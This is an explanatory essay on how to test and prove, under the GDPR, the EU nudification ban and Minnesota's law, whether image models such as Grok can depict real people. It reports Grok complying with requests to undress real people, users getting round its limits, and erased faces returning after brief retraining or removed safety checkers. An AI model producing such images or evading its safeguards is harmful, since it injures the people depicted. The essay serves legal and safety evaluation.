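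The design's strengths are that the faces came from known photos, so nobody had to argue about chance resemblance, and that the warnings showed Grok sometimes complied even when the request said that consent was missing. Repeating the test was also sensible, but the second round can't establish with certainty that the safeguards had improved. In a hypothetical example, if Grok complied with 30 of 50 requests in one round and 22 of 50 in the next, a difference at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

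A court could make such tests more useful by asking for them in a standard form. The journalists would register their requests beforehand, keep every result including the refusals, and repeat the same set after each announced fix, along with a new set. The results would show whether the company had repaired the failures it knew about and whether the repair extended to other requests. If the model went from fulfilling 60% of the old requests to 2%, but still fulfilled 50% of the new ones, the company would mostly have blocked the published examples.

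### When the statement itself is the offence

xAI has continued to describe its safeguards as strict. It did so in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which an appeals court has suspended for now, as The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. InternetUA adds that the company has begun to sue users who, it says, got round Grok's technical limits to make sexual images of people without their consent. Those suits may deter some users, but they are hard to combine with a claim that Grok can't make such images. To win one, the company would have to prove that its own safeguard failed.

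Virginia and Oregon filed suits on 23 November 2026 alleging that statements about safeguards were misleading to consumers. The central issue in such a case is whether the company's words gave people a false impression, even if no particular victim comes forward. Asato, by contrast, must persuade a court that the company wronged her, and Offlimits had to show an urgent need for an order.

The exact wording then matters. One successful attempt would disprove the claim that "Grok cannot undress real people". "We have added safeguards" may be literally true however badly the safeguards work, so a state would have to argue that consumers took it to mean that they were effective. A developer that advertises that its model "cannot depict P" has made the first kind of claim, which is easier to disprove. A narrower statement of what a tester tried and found would be easier to defend.

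A test in June is weak evidence that a company's statement in January was false at the time, because the software may have changed in between. The strongest evidence would be a test from the same week as the statement or the company's own records. If those records showed that staff already knew of successful requests when the company announced that the problem was solved, a state would hardly need to test the service.

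## What standard of proof the laws set

A service that refuses 99,999 of every 100,000 requests for an intimate picture of a real person may satisfy the EU's new ban on systems that make such pictures. Under Minnesota's 2026 law, the one picture it does produce could bring a penalty of up to $500,000. Under EU data protection law, the refusal rate is not enough on its own, because someone may still be able to extract information about the person from the model's weights.

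None of these laws in itself forbids a model from producing an ordinary picture of P, such as one of P at a desk. The two bans cover only intimate or sexual pictures, although P may have other rights under national law. Testing whether the model can draw P's face therefore gives direct evidence under data protection law, but only indirect evidence under the bans.

### An insignificant likelihood

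In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The Board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The answer matters because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. A developer may still use a model that isn't anonymous, but it needs a legal basis and has to respect people's rights, such as P's right to object.

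Personal data from training can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, so the Board doesn't accept that weights are anonymous just because they are numbers. Extracted data can relate to a person even if it is inaccurate. A developer therefore can't avoid the GDPR merely by showing that its model depicts P's face slightly inaccurately.

To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions take into account every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. In symbols, the test is roughly

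$$\Pr(\text{means } m \text{ yields personal data about } i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ and every reasonably likely } m$$

The Board gives no value for ε, so a developer can't tell from the opinion whether a bound of 0.1% on the rate of likenesses would be low enough.

Because the test for anonymity must be met "for every person", a model that still draws Taylor Swift from her name isn't anonymous, even if its developer has erased P. Successful concept erasure may answer P's own complaint, but it doesn't take the model outside the GDPR.

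Whether an attacker is reasonably likely to use a given means depends on its cost, the time it takes, the available technology, what else the attacker knows and how the developer released the model. The EDPB lets authorities expect different levels of testing for a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways, and for one that only employees can reach. It also notes that measures affecting a model's outputs may make queries safer without making direct extraction harder. A face matcher that checks finished pictures for P is one such measure.

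The Board lists attacks that a developer's tests could cover:

- membership inference, which tries to establish whether somebody's data was in the training set, and attribute inference, which tries to deduce a fact about a person
- exfiltration, or getting data out of the model
- regurgitation, in which the model outputs its training data
- model inversion and reconstruction attacks, which try to rebuild training data from the model

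It adds that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested.

The developer also has to keep records, which ideally include its risk assessment, its data protection officer's advice, the sources of the training data, and what it did at each stage to keep personal data out. An authority should look for records of who ran the tests, when, how and to what extent, and of the results. The Board mentions the ratio of training data to parameters as well, because it may affect how much a model memorises.

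If an authority can't confirm from all this that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has produced a picture of P. In the Amsterdam case, by contrast, Offlimits had to give the judge reasons to doubt xAI's safeguards before the companies had to show that the safeguards worked.

### A face recovered by inversion

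The opinion doesn't discuss erased image models, and its term "model inversion" can be confused with latent inversion. In the research the Board draws on, model inversion usually means reconstructing training data, such as a face, from a trained model. Latent inversion starts from a picture the tester already has, so a developer could truthfully report testing for model inversion without having run latent inversion.

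The Board's conditions concern data that comes out of the model and is about people whose data trained it. A face therefore doesn't clearly count against the developer if it may have come from the tester's own photos. The attacker's other information also matters under the opinion, and an attacker who needs 25 photos of P already knows what P looks like.

If inversion recovers P far more easily than it recovers the matched controls, an authority could then ask whether anyone is reasonably likely to use the method. That likelihood is hard to deny for published weights, since the software runs on ordinary graphics cards. If the model never leaves the developer's servers, the authority would have to consider whether an employee or someone who steals the model might use it.

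A model whose developer has erased celebrities with ESD can depict them again after training on pictures of other people. This result needs less interpretation. The attack requires little more than the weights and a short training run, so such a model would probably fail the Board's test if its developer published it.

P would still have some protection against uploads if the model were found to be anonymous. The EDPB says the GDPR applies to personal data that a company processes while running an anonymous model, and an uploaded photo of P is personal data.

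But the finding could be very valuable to a developer that trained on P's photos unlawfully. The Board considers that if the developer later made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the lawfulness of running the model. The developer therefore has a strong reason to claim removal when it has achieved only suppression, and the authority has a reason to demand tests of the weights.

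### Reasonable and adequate safeguards

The EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* confirms. The ban was a late addition to a law meant to simplify the AI Act. The Commission hadn't proposed it, but the Council and Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A new position of 16 June replaced the one Parliament voted for on 26 March, according to a document from the Council of the EU (2026).

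The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bars companies from putting a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material. The latter means realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent.

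For a general-purpose image model to fall under the ban, the forbidden output must also be "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse. Companies may still develop models technically capable of making such images, so they don't have to remove P's face, or anyone else's, from the weights.

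The recitals, which explain the rules, mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and handling complaints. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is less strict than the article's "reliably prevent", and neither sets a numerical threshold.

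A measured success rate is therefore much more useful here than in a dispute over the word "cannot". Suppose one of 2,000 requests produces an intimate picture of a consenting volunteer. The tester should repeat that request, perhaps 100 times. If it succeeds 30 times, the outcome is clearly reproducible. If it never succeeds again, the true rate for that request could still be about 3%, and an authority would have to decide whether that is enough.

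To compare its safeguards with the state of the art, a developer also has to test other services. If competitors let through one request in 100,000 on the same test, a developer that lets through one in 2,000 will have trouble calling its safeguards adequate. A safeguard that matches the best in December may also lag behind by June, even if its failure rate hasn't changed.

A developer also needs records of what it did after complaints. If P reports a picture and the request that produced it still works three weeks later, a low overall failure rate isn't evidence that the developer corrects misuse. The records should include the request, the date of the report, the change to the safeguards, and the results of retesting the request and some variations of it.

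For published weights, much depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Switching off a separate safety checker takes only a small code change, so I doubt it would qualify. Training a new face into the model may well qualify, even though it can take only minutes. Somebody who downloads a finished add-on does no training, and the article doesn't settle whether that counts. The recitals say only that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and name open-source releases as an example.

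The Commission's guidelines for the ban may help. A consultation on the draft runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), an AI-written news item that links to the Commission's pages.

According to the recitals of the EU ban, realism depends on how the face, voice or body is depicted, however unlikely the scene. A lifelike intimate picture of P on the moon would qualify, but a cartoon would not. This settles an argument that may arise over realism, since SpaceXSI has defended itself against Jess Asato's claim in London by calling the remaining pictures of her implausible.

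The authorities can gather evidence beyond the images they can get a public chatbot to draw. The Commission's AI Office is usually responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can demand information and order inspections, and misleading answers can lead to fines. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for breaking the ban itself at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

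NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began. That is too soon to judge whether enforcement will work. These sites should be the easy cases, because advertising that they undress people shows their intended purpose, so their safeguards hardly matter.

### Liability for the picture itself

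Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits offering people tools that "nudify" pictures. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the definition. Nudifying means altering or generating a picture to show an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable person did not show, with a result so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

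The quality of the developer's safeguards doesn't affect whether this definition is met. For a test, the main evidence is the original picture, the output, and a record showing that the tool made the output from that picture. P's friends or a face matcher can help establish who is in the output, but a court would still have to judge whether a reasonable person would believe it.

The definition fits an uploaded photo better than a face the model generates from its weights. If a user typed only P's name, P would have to identify an original picture, and a developer might argue that there wasn't one. P could answer that the definition covers generated pictures as well as altered ones.

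xAI sued on 27 July and objected that the law applies even to tools with safeguards. One can see why that worries a company with many users. Suppose its service receives 120,000 forbidden requests a year from Minnesota and its safeguards fail once in 100,000. It would produce 1.2 forbidden pictures a year on average, and could face $600,000 in penalties if each one drew the maximum. To show with 95% confidence that it averages no more than one a year, it would need 360,000 test requests without a single failure.

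The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that the state was regulating what a tool can do, not what anyone says with it. It compared such technology to lock picks, and said that selling them is not the same as reading the books behind the lock. It also argued that compliance would put little burden on xAI, because the company's declaration described image editing as a feature it could deactivate selectively.

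If xAI switches image editing off for Minnesota, testing the block becomes much simpler than testing a filter. Every edit should fail, so testers could use harmless requests, such as changing the colour of a wall. They would have to try every app and website from inside the state, and should also check whether users there can get round the block by appearing to be elsewhere.

xAI told the court that it already forbids users to nudify real people and bans those who do. The state argued that xAI's interests therefore conflict with those of users who want such pictures, so it can't assert free-speech rights on their behalf. The state also quoted a stock-market filing in which SpaceX conceded that the company may lack "insight into, or control over" what others do with its AI.

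How much safeguards matter may depend on which constitutional test the courts choose. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which a state generally has to show that no less restrictive law would achieve its purpose. The company could then point to the EU, which bans only systems without adequate safeguards. Minnesota argues for intermediate scrutiny, under which the law doesn't have to be the least restrictive option as long as it doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

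The trial court hasn't decided this. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) attributes the refusal to xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September, the court also refused to block the law while the lawsuit continues. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that the court again cited the delay and found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State".

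Neither ruling settled whether the law is constitutional, and neither is evidence that Grok's safeguards work or fail. An appeals court has since suspended the law, The Jakarta Post reported, so Minnesota can't currently enforce it against xAI.

### The same findings under each law

The table applies the three standards to some possible findings. It assumes that the developer has published the weights and that Minnesota's law is in force.

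| Finding | Is the model anonymous? | EU ban | Minnesota's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's name produces ordinary portraits of P | No, if chance can't explain it | Not covered | Not covered |
| P's face returns after training on pictures of other people | Almost certainly not | Not covered, unless the pictures are intimate | Not covered, unless the pictures are intimate |
| Inversion recovers P no better than strangers | Supports the claim for P, but not for everyone else | Says little about the safeguards | Says little about the tool |
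| One request in 100,000 produces an intimate edit of an uploaded photo | Says little, because the photo supplied the face | May be lawful if the safeguards are adequate | Probably a violation |

### Who may make the test images

If a model can make a forbidden picture, a test that shows this will produce one. When the picture is child sexual abuse material, the tester may commit a serious crime by producing it. This problem has already affected the evidence in Amsterdam, where the companies had not tested prompts that gave a minor's age.

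The EU regulation allows for such tests but doesn't directly authorise anyone to run them. Its ban on child abuse material has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which applies when the person had lawful authority to act. The regulation's recitals include tests of whether a system complies with the ban among the cases this exception covers. A tester therefore has to check the criminal law of the country where the test takes place.

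In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for child sexual abuse material. The government said the change would also help testers check for safeguards against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Authorised testing can produce much better evidence than waiting for abuse to appear online, but outsiders can't lawfully repeat the tests. Testers should therefore report the number of attempts, the kinds of request and the failure rate, and a second authorised tester should check a sample.

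For intimate pictures of adults, the EU recitals contain no similar passage about testing. Testing with consenting volunteers is safer, because the ban doesn't cover pictures that the person shown has explicitly agreed to. Volunteers should agree in writing to the particular kinds of picture, who will see them and when they will be deleted.

The definition in Minnesota's law doesn't mention consent, so a volunteer's agreement might not protect a service that produced the picture in the state. A tester would be safer getting legal advice first, or switching off the image generator and checking only whether the system allows or refuses a request.

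### Orders to delete a whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes avoided the problem of proving removal by ordering companies to delete entire models. The best-known case is against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, used their photos to develop it, and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts.

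Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those people's photos and videos, as well as the face templates of users who hadn't given express consent. It also had 90 days to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, and had to confirm that deletion to the FTC in writing. The FTC used a similar remedy in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops.

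Everalbum's models recognised faces and didn't draw them, but the remedy would work the same way for an image generator. Nobody would need to invert embeddings or measure relearning speed, because there would be no edited model left to test. The developer could train a new model without P's photos, and P could then ask for evidence about its training data.

The written confirmation is hard to verify. An inspector can check that a file is gone from a particular server, but not that no employee, customer or backup has a copy. The FTC can demand records and pursue a company that lies, which makes the confirmation somewhat more credible. An order could produce better evidence by requiring the company, before it deletes anything, to list every copy and every model derived from it, with a cryptographic hash of each file. If the company has already published the weights, deleting its own copy gives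 P almost no protection.
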